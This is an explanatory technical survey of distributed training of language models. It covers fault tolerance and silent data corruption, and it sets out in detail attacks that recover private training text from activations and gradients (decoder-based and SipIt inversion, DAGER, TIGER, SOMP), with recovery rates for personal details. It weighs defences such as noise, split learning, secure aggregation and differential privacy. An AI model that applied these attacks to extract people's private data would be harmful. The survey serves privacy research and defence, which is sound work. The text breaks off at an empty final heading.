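Data-parallel runs can confine a failure to one copy of the model. Meta's design divides the cluster into 10–20 groups of thousands of GPUs, each training its own copy, and a failure restarts only the group that contains the broken machine. The other groups don't wait for it to catch up when it returns. For example, a returning participant B loads the current weights, 3 and 0.5, while participant A computes its gradients, −1 and −6. B contributes zeros to the exchange. Both participants then apply the sum of the gradients and hold the same weights, 3.01 and 0.56, for the next step. In the test with about 98,000 GPUs, the design cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this would raise effective training time from 44% to 80%.

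DiLoCo should suit unreliable machines even better, because participants exchange results so rarely. A participant that crashes just before an exchange in a run like Covenant-72B loses up to 20 minutes of its own work and nobody else's. The original method still waits for everyone at each exchange, but *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Each participant in this system, called a learner, is a group of chips with a full copy of the model. A central program stores the shared weights and updates one part of them at each step. It waits until a minimum number of learners have reported, allows a short grace period for others, then averages whatever has arrived, giving more weight to learners that processed more text. A learner that returns after a long absence gets the current state from another learner.

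The team tested the system by simulating failures while training a 5-billion-parameter model. They assumed 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for data-parallel training that could shrink and continue after a failure. Average scores on text tests were almost the same, at 69.8 and 69.7.

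In a test with eight learners of different speeds, waiting for all of them kept the chips busy 84% of the time. Going ahead as soon as one learner reported kept them busy 100% of the time, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace period kept the chips fully busy and raised the score to 37.0. The system was designed for one company's chips, and its central program runs on very stable machines. An open run would need someone trustworthy to operate that program.

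Covenant-72B relied on spare participants. Its organisers set the rewards so that there were usually slightly more active participants than the 20 whose updates could be averaged in each round, and others could quickly replace anyone who left. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 updates were averaged. The validator rejected some submissions, so the difference is not a count of failures. Even with spares, participation fell in the middle of the run, and the organisers extended the training plan by 13,500 local steps to reach the planned amount of text.

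### When a machine gives wrong answers

Checkpoints and spare machines help only if somebody notices the failure. Silent data corruption can go unnoticed for a long time, and the run may save the damaged weights in its checkpoints. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's count of six interruptions from this cause during 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. On Meta's later cluster of 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers, sometimes after days of searching. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

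Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained identical models on each of them and on a healthy server. The errors were usually small. In the worst case, the error in the weight gradient was 5.1% of the size of the true gradient. Models trained from scratch had loss curves that matched the healthy server's, even as their weights drifted apart. But when models were fine-tuned on one question-answering task, the loss jumped suddenly on three servers. Two of those models recovered, but the third model's loss jumped near the end of training, and it scored zero.

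Larger samples of faults are available only in simulation. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) injected error patterns from a detailed simulation of an Nvidia H100 chip into 7,664 complete training runs. The models were small, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, and one of the 16 GPUs was faulty in each run. Between 57% and 76% of runs, depending on the number format, ended within 1% of the normal perplexity. The others crashed or ended with a different perplexity, and in some of them model quality fell without any invalid values to warn the engineers.

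Errors in weight gradients did little harm, because the update rule smooths them over time and averaging across 16 GPUs dilutes them. Errors in activations, or in the gradients passed back between layers, did more damage. Pipeline stages send each other these values, and a single pipeline has no second copy to average them with.

One remedy is to repeat a training step when its weight update looks suspicious. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that this worked against occasional errors in models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. A permanently faulty machine could make the same error again, so the repeat should run on a different machine. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on the matrix multiplications, but these missed errors and raised false alarms. They suggest adding a machine that repeats one participant's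 work at each step and compares the gradients. In an open run, a mismatch would not show whether the participant's machine was faulty or the participant was lying.

### Disconnecting on purpose

A participant can also cause a failure deliberately by switching off its own machine, which requires no access to data or values. The harm depends on the timing and the design of the run.

The checkpoint calculation assumes that failures come at random moments. In the run with six machines and hourly saves, a random failure comes every 10 hours and destroys half an hour of work on average. A participant who disconnects 59 minutes after every save, and then rejoins, would destroy 59 minutes of work each time. If the run had no spare copy of that participant's stage, it would never get past the same checkpoint, even if the other five machines kept working. Saving at unpredictable times would help, as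 would making participants wait before rejoining.

An attacker who leaves repeatedly could also exploit time limits. In a set-up like Aljbab and Barrak's pipeline, each departure would leave the other machines idle for ten minutes. Where the system reroutes work or proceeds with whichever machines have reported, one attacker wastes much less, perhaps the work on a single piece of text or a short grace period. An attacker running several machines under different names is more dangerous. If those machines held every copy of one stage and left together, the stage's current weights would be lost and the run would have to go back to the last checkpoint.

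The experiments described here test accidental crashes and departures. Aljbab and Barrak killed processes on a fixed schedule, Google's team generated failures at random, and Ryabinin and colleagues' simulation removed machines from randomly chosen stages. An attacker who picks the worst moment or the weakest stage could do more damage than their figures suggest, and the disconnection would look like an ordinary network fault. Rewards discourage this only if the attacker wants them. A participant who kept leaving Covenant-72B would have earned less, but a rival company might accept that loss.

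## Can a participant read the training text from the activations it receives?

Machine 2 receives the activation 6 but never the input 2. Without any information about machine 1's weight, it can't work out the input, because 6 could come from an input of 2 and a weight of 3, or from an input of 3 and a weight of 2. If it has the weight, 3, it can divide 6 by 3 to get the input.

Machine 2 doesn't need machine 1's exact weight to recover the input. Suppose training started from a public model in which that weight was 3, and one step raised it to 3.01. Machine 2 receives 6.02. Dividing by the public weight gives about 2.007, and if inputs have to be whole numbers, the input must have been 2. Text is similar because a model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, so an attacker's estimate only has to be closer to the right token than to any other.

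Real layers are much harder to reverse than a multiplication, but Dai and colleagues' activation inversion attack uses the public starting model in the same way.

### Stealing text from a fine-tuning run

The attacker holds one middle stage while the initiator fine-tunes a public model, training it further on a smaller set of private text. The attacker can tell the kind of model from its own layers, and it downloads the public version.

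Dai and colleagues first checked how much fine-tuning changes the activations. They ran the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity was close to 1 in the early layers and stayed above 0.5 in the later ones.

The attacker therefore runs Wikipedia articles through the public copies of the layers before its stage and saves each article with the resulting activations. It then uses these pairs to train a decoder, a second language model that takes activations as input and learns to output the text that produced them. Finally, the attacker feeds the decoder the activations recorded during the private run.

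Earlier attacks on federated learning used gradients. The attacker guesses a text, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until its gradient matches the one the victim sent. This requires the whole model, but a stage holds only some of the layers and sees only their weight gradients. Dai and colleagues therefore used activations instead.

The obstacle is smaller than they suggest, because an attacker can also use the public model in place of the missing layers when matching gradients. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, had already done this in split learning, where a data owner keeps the first and last layers of a model and a server computes the rest. The server, acting as the attacker, trains a decoder using the public weights, then refines the recovered text until it reproduces the activations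 and activation gradients that the server received.

### How much text came back

Dai and colleagues tested GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), Bloom-7B1 (7.1 billion) and LLaMA3-8B (8 billion). They divided each model into six stages and had the participant running the third try to recover the training text from the activations it received. The private data were scientific papers, web pages, a mixed collection called the Pile, and 1,000 invented personal records. They fine-tuned for five epochs, or passes through the data, so that the model would overfit and its activations would drift as far as possible from those of the public version.

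They scored the recovered text with ROUGE-1, which measures its word overlap with the original on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.80 to 0.84 for the personal records and 0.88 to 0.98 for the other texts. Text can score high even if a phone number has a wrong digit, so they also counted how often the attack recovered a detail exactly, ignoring spaces and punctuation.

| Detail recovered exactly | GPT2-XL | Bloom-7B1 | LLaMA3-8B |
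|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Job | 97% | 98% | 89% |
| Social security number | 76% | 57% | 38% |
| Home address | 56% | 57% | 41% |
| Email address | 55% | 62% | 42% |
| Phone number | 25% | 42% | 16% |
| Fax number | 25% | 48% | 20% |
| Bitcoin address | 22% | 4% | 3% |
| UUID (a long random identifier) | 17% | 4% | 10% |

In their introduction, Dai and colleagues attribute the 62% for email addresses to GPT2-XL, but their detailed results give that figure for Bloom-7B1. Errors in the long strings were usually limited to a few characters, with over 80% of each string correct. The records were randomly generated, so a decoder trained on Wikipedia could not have guessed the phone numbers and must have recovered them from the activations. The records repeat a few stock sentences, though, and real files would be messier.

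For comparison, Dai and colleagues tried two attacks that prompt the finished model. One gives the model the other details in a person's record and lets it continue the text. The other uses 64 known records to train a prompt that extracts the rest. The best result was 18% of email addresses recovered from Bloom-7B1, and neither attack recovered anything from LLaMA3-8B. These attacks can only extract what the model has memorised, whereas a participant in the training receives a representation of every passage it processes.

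The attack worked about equally well on models from 355 million to 7.1 billion parameters. It failed on the private data when the decoder's architecture differed from the victim's. Decoders built from Mistral or Qwen2.5 layers did well on Wikipedia text, but their perplexity on the private data was between 25 and 7,400, compared with 2 to 17 for a matching decoder. An attacker can easily avoid this problem by downloading a model of the right type.

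In a real run, a participant would also receive activations during the first epoch, when the private model is still almost identical to the public one (and exactly identical in the first step). This would make the attack easier than it is after five epochs of drift, which was meant to be the difficult case. However, where a stage has several copies, as in SWARM and Agora, the attack would be harder because each participant receives only part of the text. With eight copies and random routing, a single attacker would have about a 49% chance (1 − (7/8)⁵) of seeing a given passage at least once in five epochs.

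### Does depth protect the text?

The attacker recovered the training text less well when Dai and colleagues moved it towards the end of the pipeline, because fine-tuning changes later layers more. Later layers also transform the text more heavily, so it seems plausible that giving strangers only later layers would keep the text safe.

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* on finished models whose weights the attacker knows. Their method needs no decoder. It starts with a guess at the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens), runs the guess through the model's layers, and adjusts it until the result matches the stolen activations. It then picks the real tokens closest to the adjusted guess. This search became unstable in deep layers, so there they limited it to combinations of a few thousand basic patterns taken from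 the model's vocabulary.

On 479 short instructions given to a 32-layer Llama 2 model, the attack recovered 53% of the texts word for word from the activations after 2 layers, 48% after 8, 27% after 24 and 4% after the last. Token overlap, measured by F1 score on a 100-point scale, fell less, from 88 to 56. The attack also worked on long texts, recovering a medical enquiry of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B with an F1 score of 87.

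*Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an even smaller effect of depth. It studies participants who run a finished model together, where the forward pass is the same as in training. For each position in the text, the attacker collects the ten tokens nearest to its estimate and ten more that a small language model considers likely. It tries them all and keeps the one whose activation best matches the one received. On airline reviews processed by the 65-billion-parameter Llama, the attack recovered 92% of tokens after 20 layers and 88% after 60, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. After 60 layers, it recovered 66% of names and other key terms in full.

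There is also a mathematical reason why depth can't be relied on to hide the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different texts almost never give the same activations in a standard language model. For any two texts, the squared distance between their final activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Real-analyticity is a strong kind of smoothness, and it means the distance is zero either for all weights or only on a set with no volume. The first case is ruled out because some weights can be constructed that give the two texts different activations. Weights drawn at random therefore have zero probability of giving both texts the same activations, and the team showed that a finite number of ordinary training steps can't move the weights into the set where this happens. They then compared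 about 5 billion pairs of texts on six models and found no pair with the same activations.

The theorem guarantees that the activations contain enough information to recover the text, but not that anyone can do so quickly. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, recovers one token at a time, which is possible because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the stolen activation, keeps that token, and moves to the second position. It uses gradients to choose good candidates rather than trying the whole vocabulary. On Llama 3.1 8B, it tried about 270 of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary (0.2%) for each position. It recovered every token in tests on texts of 10 to 20 tokens. On GPT-2 Small, this took an average of 28 seconds per text, compared with more than an hour for random guessing, and the time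 rose only slightly in deeper layers.

Some of the remaining errors in other attacks come from stopping the search too early. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reconstructed 10-token texts from the last layer of GPT-2. Trying more candidate tokens raised their share of exact matches from 66.9% to 97.5%.

### Runs that start from random weights

Nikolaou and colleagues' proof holds from a model's first random weights onwards, so the activations also identify the text in a run from scratch. An attacker holding middle layers would still have trouble recovering that text, because SipIt needs the weights of all the earlier layers to test its guesses, and no public model has them.

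A decoder needs examples of text paired with activations from the same model, but not the model's weights. Dong and colleagues' attacker gets these examples by submitting its own text to the victim's model. A middle stage can't do that if the initiator supplies all the text. Weights also change quickly early in training, so old examples would soon be out of date. The experiments described here all use already trained models, so they don't measure how much protection the changing weights give.

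An attacker might get the missing weights in other ways. In SWARM, a newcomer copies the current weights of the stage it joins, so someone who registered under several names could collect the weights of the earlier stages one by one. The attacker would not need to do this if the organisers published intermediate versions of their model.

Dong and colleagues also found that their search works much less well when the attacker has only an approximate copy of the model. They used Llama 3 to attack two models derived from it, a medical version and Llama 3.1, and reached an F1 score of 43 at best, even after training the copy to imitate the target. With the right weights, the search had reached 98 on the same kind of text. A decoder trained on Llama 3.1 and used on Llama 3 did better, scoring 79 in its best setting. This supports Dai and colleagues' choice of a decoder for fine-tuned models.

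Light fine-tuning protects the text even less. LoRA, a widely used method, freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Qu and colleagues' attacker did not know these additions, but by alternating between estimating them and estimating the text, it still got 85% to 90% of tokens right on three models fine-tuned with LoRA.

Leaks matter only if the training text is secret. Training from scratch takes so much text that it usually relies on public sources, as the Covenant-72B run did. A hospital or law firm with confidential files is more likely to fine-tune an existing open model, which is when inversion works best.

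### Adding noise

The simplest defence is to add noise to the activations before sending them. If machine 1 sent 6.9 instead of 6, an attacker dividing by 3 would get 2.3 and round it to the correct input, 2. If it sent 7.8, the attacker would get 2.6 and choose 3, but machine 2 would also be working with a badly wrong value. SipIt still recovers the text if the noise is smaller than half the distance between the activations of the two closest candidate tokens.

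In experiments with finished models, noise ruined the output before it stopped the attack. When Qu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the activations, the attacker's accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 87.7%. At a standard deviation of 1, it was still 79.5%, and the model's text was much worse, with a perplexity of 14.2. Rounding the activations to 4 bits greatly reduced recovery of the text but raised perplexity to 28.3.

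Dong and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, to measure how much each defence harmed the model. They added noise to the input embeddings of Llama 3 8B and had a decoder read the activations at layer 16. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut the score to below 40%, yet the decoder recovered almost as much text as it did without noise. Noise of 0.05 or more stopped the decoder but also reduced the score to the level of guessing. Setting a random 70% of the activations to zero had a similar effect on the score, and the recovered text still kept much of the original meaning.

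Tests on finished models can't show whether a model trained with noise would learn to tolerate it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that noise fails in fine-tuning for a different reason. A server with a copy of the last layers can run them on its own output and read the model's predictions of the next tokens, which are guesses at the private text. To hide the text, noise would have to make those predictions wrong, which would defeat the purpose of the training. The argument is strongest once the model has learned the text well, since early predictions will often be wrong.

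A more selective method, from *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026), trains a model to send activations that contain as little information about the input as possible while remaining useful for the task. This reduced the success of attacks on a model that had already been trained by up to 35%, so most of the leak remained.

### Keeping the first layers at home

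The initiator can instead compute the first layers itself and send strangers only their output. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because the calculation is the same wherever the layers run. Chen and colleagues note that one step of split learning matches a step of ordinary training. However, the initiator needs hardware to run its share of the layers. In Chen and colleagues' example, the data owner keeps the first two and last two of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers, which takes little hardware. But Dong and colleagues recovered over half of their short texts word for word from the activations after two layers of a model the same size.

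An owner gains little protection by computing more of the layers itself. In Qu and colleagues' test, computing 60 of the model's 80 layers instead of 20 would have reduced the attacker's accuracy by less than four percentage points, and the owner would have been doing three quarters of the work it wanted others to do.

The owner could also fine-tune its own layers and keep the new weights secret. Chen and colleagues found that this gives weak protection, because the weights stay close enough to the public ones for the attack to work. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also describes an active attack, feature-space hijacking, in which the server sends back false gradients that train the owner's layers to produce activations it can easily turn back into text. Freezing the first layers would prevent this, but they would then be identical to the public ones.

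If the owner also keeps the last layers, it does not have to send the server the correct next tokens. The server still receives activations from the owner's first layers and produces the activations for the owner's last layers. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) considers a server that collects both sets of activations while the owner uses the fine-tuned model, to try to reconstruct the owner's questions and the model's answers.

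Jin and colleagues' own defence, PrivPair, changes the activations in a way only the owner can undo. In the toy example, suppose the owner keeps the first layer and the server multiplies by 0.5. The owner adds a secret 4 to its activation and sends 10 instead of 6. The server returns 5, and the owner subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2 to get the correct output, 3. Subtraction doesn't work with real layers, so PrivPair trains two small networks together on public text. One disguises the outgoing activations, and the other corrects what comes back, based on what the first one changed.

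Jin and colleagues report strong protection with a modest loss of quality. Their design assumes a passive server and keeps the server's layers frozen, so only the owner's layers are trained. That may be enough for adapting a finished model to a company's documents, but it would not work for a run in which strangers must train the layers they hold.

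## What do gradients and weight updates reveal, and how can data be protected?

Participants in a data-parallel run exchange weight gradients or pseudo-gradients, which can also reveal the training text. Unlike a participant that runs one pipeline stage, each holds the whole model, so it has the exact weights that the others start from, even if the run began with random weights.

Gradient leakage matters most when participants bring their own private text, as a group of hospitals might. If the initiator hands out the text instead, each participant can already read its own share, and the gradients can expose only other participants' shares.

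### Recovering a single input

Neurons in many layers add a constant, called a bias, after multiplying inputs by weights. Suppose machine 1's bias is 0, which leaves every number in the toy example unchanged. Raising the bias slightly would raise the activation by the same amount, so the bias gradient equals the activation gradient, −0.5. The weight gradient is the activation gradient times the input, or −0.5 × 2 = −1. Anyone who receives both gradients can divide −1 by −0.5 to recover the private input, 2.

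In *From Efficiency to Leakage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule for a neuron in a real layer, where the input is a list of numbers. The rule recovers the input exactly if the neuron is active and the gradient comes from one input. Without the bias gradient, the toy example is ambiguous, because an input of 1 with a target of 3.5 would also produce the weight gradients −1 and −6.

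Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient also recovers the activation that enters a pipeline stage. Machine 2's weight gradient is −6 and its bias gradient would be −1, so the activation is 6. In SWARM, the copies of a stage average their weight gradients, so a machine running one copy might learn about activations that another copy processed and try to turn them into text. Agora's contributors never send each other gradients, which prevents this leak.

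### How batches mix the inputs

Participants normally compute one gradient from a batch of many passages. Suppose participant A trains on its own example (input 2, target 4) and B's (input 1, target 1) in the same step. The average weight gradient on machine 1 is −0.375, as before. The bias gradients are −0.5 and 0.25, which average −0.125. Dividing the average weight gradient by the average bias gradient now gives 3, which is neither input.

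An attacker can still use the mixture to narrow down the text. In a real layer, each token's input is a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the width of the model. The weight gradient is a table whose columns are weighted sums of these input lists. If *d* is 3 and the batch has two tokens, all the columns lie in one plane in three-dimensional space. The inputs of the two real tokens also lie in that plane, but another token's input almost certainly does not. The attacker can therefore test each token in the vocabulary and discard those whose inputs lie outside the plane.

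With three tokens, the columns can span the whole space, so every candidate passes the test. The test fails once the number of tokens in the batch reaches roughly the model's width. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) calls this limit the wall.

### Attacks on text from 2019 to 2024

Gradient inversion is the recovery of training data from gradients. In 2019 Zhu and colleagues published the first attack that starts with random data and adjusts it until its gradient matches the real one. They developed it for images, but it also recovered part of the text used to train BERT, an early language model, according to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025).

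Text is harder to recover from gradients than images are, because words are discrete and can't be slightly wrong in the way a pixel can. *Learning to Invert* (2022) explains that attackers got around this by adjusting continuous embeddings and then choosing the nearest real tokens. The survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a 2021 attack recovered up to half of the tokens on average.

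LAMP (2022) alternated between adjusting the embeddings and rearranging the words, and used a second language model, such as GPT-2, to pick out fluent sequences. FILM (2022) first recovered the words without their order, then searched for sentences that used them. *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the largest batch as one text for the 2019 attack, 4 for LAMP and 128 for FILM. But Shrikanth and colleagues say that FILM recovers little of value as batches grow.

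*DAGER* (2024) used the geometric test described above and was the first attack to recover whole batches of text exactly. It handled batches of up to 128 texts, with ROUGE scores above 0.99. The attack's need for very precise gradients turned out to be a weakness.

### What attackers could recover by 2026

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) recovers text from gradients that mix larger numbers of examples. The attack uses the gradient to find plausible tokens, builds candidate sentences from them, and computes the gradient each sentence would produce. It then picks the few sentences whose gradients best add up to the observed one. On batches of eight film reviews given to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the recovered text had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.69 for DAGER. SOMP still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128.

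*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) made the geometric test less brittle. The attack gradually moves each guessed embedding closer to the space that the gradient's columns define, across 15 layers, instead of accepting or rejecting tokens outright. On Gemma 3 4B, it scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on batches of one to eight passages of 16 tokens each. Storing the gradients in a 16-bit format, which is common in training, lowered its score on batches of four from 0.99 to 0.95 and reduced DAGER's to zero.

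In all these attacks a server sees each participant's gradient, but Shrikanth and colleagues' attacker is an ordinary participant who sees only the average. The attacker subtracts their own contribution to get the average of everyone else's. Many models have separate tables for input and output tokens. In these models, only tokens that occurred in the text have non-zero gradients in the input table, so the attacker can tell which words were used. The attacker builds candidate sentences from these words and keeps those whose gradients appear in the average at a consistent strength, then subtracts those gradients and searches what is left.

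In one test, four other participants each trained a 160-million-parameter model on 32 sentences of at most 16 tokens. The attack's first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and further passes brought the total to 100. The number of tokens in that batch was up to 2.7 times the model's width. With 512 shorter sentences, the share recovered fell to between 41% and 43%, and with much more text it approached zero.

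The abstract reports 100% precision, meaning that every sentence the attack accepted was real, but precision fell to 80% on 64-token e-mails and 67% on 96-token e-mails. The full method also needs a model that runs its attention and feed-forward parts in parallel, as GPT-J does. A reduced version works on models that run them one after the other, but less precisely.

Participants who fine-tune only small added layers, as in LoRA, send far fewer numbers. Meerza and colleagues say this makes training data harder to recover, but they designed their attack to work on such updates. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) describes another attack on these updates.

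### Learning about the data without recovering it

In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. The attacker already has the text, but learning whether it was included can itself be harmful, for example if it shows that someone's record was in a hospital's cancer data.

The simplest version uses the loss. When participant A trains on its example with a learning rate of 0.01, the loss on that example falls from 0.5 to about 0.20. The loss on B's example, which A did not use, rises from 0.125 to about 0.235. An attacker who had both examples would guess that A had trained on the one whose loss fell.

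In property inference, an attacker tries to learn general facts about the data, such as the main language of the documents or how many patients have a certain disease. Lu and colleagues note that the attacker needs examples labelled with the property. The attacker can compute updates from its own text with and without the property, train a classifier to distinguish them, and apply it to a real update. Large batches probably protect less well against this, because mixing thousands of passages hides single sentences but not what most of the passages have in common.

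### What survives many local steps and compression

The successful attacks on text work on updates that mix far fewer tokens than those in a large run over the internet. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens at every step, and 30 steps went into one pseudo-gradient. Each pseudo-gradient therefore mixed about 11.8 million tokens, or 1,440 times the model's width of 8,192. Shrikanth and colleagues reported their best recovery rates for token counts up to 4 times the width.

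Local steps alone give less protection. Li and Li recovered GPT-2's training text with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.99 after two local epochs and 0.96 after 20. Shrikanth and colleagues found the same recovery rate across 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps. But each of Covenant-72B's steps added new text, unlike an extra epoch, which repeats the same text.

*Communication-Efficient Differentially Private Gradient Tracking for Distributed Optimization via Local Updates* (2026) proves that an observer can reconstruct every participant's gradients in one method with a local step between exchanges. Participants in that method share two lists of numbers at each exchange, which gives the observer enough equations to solve for the gradients. In DiLoCo, each participant shares only the total of its local steps. In the toy example, participant A's first weight moved by 0.01 and then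 by about 0.007, but other participants receive only the sum, 0.017, which many other pairs of steps could have produced.

The update rule obscures the input further. Covenant-72B's participants used AdamW, which scales each weight's step according to its past gradients. Shi and colleagues point out that AdamW's first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, up or down, whatever the gradient's size. In the toy example, the weight and the bias would both rise by about 0.01, so dividing one change by the other would give 1 instead of the input, 2.

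Compression removes most of what remains, since participants send only a small fraction of the values. But it does not guarantee safety. Dai and colleagues cite *Learning to Invert* as an attack that gets past it.

Nobody appears to have published a test of gradient inversion on pseudo-gradients like Covenant-72B's. Recovering whole passages from them looks very unlikely given the amount of text involved, but this judgement is based on smaller experiments. Those experiments may also overstate the danger in other settings. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that many attacks rely on simplified models or training conditions that differ from real deployments.

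The Covenant-72B validator checks for copying by testing whether an update came from the participant's own share of the text, which is essentially a membership test. This can work only if the compressed pseudo-gradients still contain information about the kind of text that produced them. Lidin and colleagues don't report how reliable the check was, but every participant could download the same updates and run a similar test.

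Data leakage matters little when the training text is public, but it matters more when a few organisations fine-tune a model together on small private collections, using small batches and exchanging updates often.

### Masking the updates

Secure aggregation lets participants compute an average without showing their own updates to anyone. For example, participant A has an update of −1 and B has an update of 0.25. They agree on a secret random number, say 7. A adds it and sends 6, and B subtracts it and sends −6.75. The server adds the two messages and gets −0.75, which is the correct total, but it cannot work out A's or B's update from either message. With more participants, every pair agrees on its own secret number.

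If B loses its connection before sending, nothing cancels the 7 in A's message and the total is useless. To prepare for this, participants can split their secrets into pieces and give them to others beforehand, so that enough of the remaining participants can rebuild a missing number. This adds rounds of communication to runs where machines leave often.

The masks would also undo much of the compression. Each Covenant-72B participant sends a different selection of weights, so the masks would have to cover every position to hide which weights were selected and still cancel. Participants could agree to send the same positions, but then each would leave out some of its own largest values.

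Masking hides each participant's update but still reveals the total. With only two participants, A can subtract its own update, −1, from the total, −0.75, to get B's update, 0.25. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack needs only the average, so secure aggregation would not stop it.

A malicious server can also extract training texts by adding a prepared layer to the model before sending it to the participants, as Shi and colleagues showed. The layer sends each text to its own neuron, which changes at most once during local training, so updates from different texts and steps don't mix. The server can then recover the texts from the total weight update. The attack recovered 59% to 79% of the samples on models up to Llama 3.2 3B, without harming the models' quality.

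Masks that cancel in a sum do not help in a single pipeline, because there is nothing to add up and the next stage needs the actual activation.

### Adding noise with a guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an observer sees. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

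Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that the results are almost equally likely with or without the record. δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If δ is 0 and an observer initially sees a 50% chance that a record was used, seeing the result can raise this to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 99.995% for ε = 10.

*Gradient Transformer* (2026) summarises the usual method, DP-SGD. The training program computes a separate gradient for each record and clips any that exceed a fixed size, meaning it shrinks them to that size. It then averages the gradients, adds random noise and tracks the total privacy loss. If the limit on the gradient for machine 1's weight is 0.5, A's gradient of −1 becomes −0.5, B's stays at 0.25, and the average is −0.125. Replacing A's record with any other could change the average by at most 0.5, so the program can add enough noise to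 hide a change of that size.

The definition covers one record at a time. If a phone number appears in a hundred passages, the guarantee for the number is much weaker than for any single passage.

Adding noise without clipping and accounting gives no such guarantee, and its effect depends on the attack. In Shrikanth and colleagues' test, the smallest amount of noise they tried cut exact recovery from 78% to zero, while clipping alone had no effect. Kalikman and colleagues' attack was much less affected by noise. The table gives its ROUGE-1 scores on Gemma 3 4B at different noise standard deviations.

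| Passages in the batch | No noise | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The model's accuracy on a question-answering task hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the largest amount in the table. Some amount of noise between 0.001 and 0.01 may therefore stop the attack without greatly reducing accuracy, but the team did not test the attack in that range.

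Experiments with the full method measure how well membership inference works, usually by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training text above a random text not used in training. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports values close to 0.5 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned with ε = 10. The formal guarantee at that ε rules out almost no attacks, so the known attacks are weaker than the worst case it allows.

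Leakage also depends on the type of layer added for fine-tuning. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 with ε between 0.5 and 5, and membership attacks did consistently better against LoRA than against a more compact type of added layer at the same ε.

The main drawbacks are heavier computation and lower accuracy. Calculating a separate gradient for each record takes a lot of computing power, and the Llama test used a small model because resources were limited. Lu and colleagues add that attackers can filter out weak noise, while strong noise makes training much less efficient.

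With secure aggregation, each participant can add less noise. If 100 participants each add independent noise and nobody sees the separate updates, each needs to add only a tenth as much as it would alone. Participants who don't add their share weaken the protection for everyone else.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. Powers give a rough idea of how this works. Multiplying 2³ by 2⁴ gives 2⁷, so someone can add 3 and 4 by multiplying two numbers that represent them. Real schemes use representations that nobody can read without the key. Participants can send their updates in this form, a server can add them up, and only the holder of the key can read the total. If every participant has the key, any one of them working with the server can decrypt everyone else's updates.

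An average needs only addition, but a pipeline stage would have to do all its multiplications on encrypted activations, along with the steps between them that are neither additions nor multiplications. Lu and colleagues consider the approach promising but say, without giving measurements, that it limits the possible calculations and takes too much time. Trusted hardware, which runs the calculation in a sealed part of a chip, is another option, but has its own problems.

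### When nobody can inspect an update

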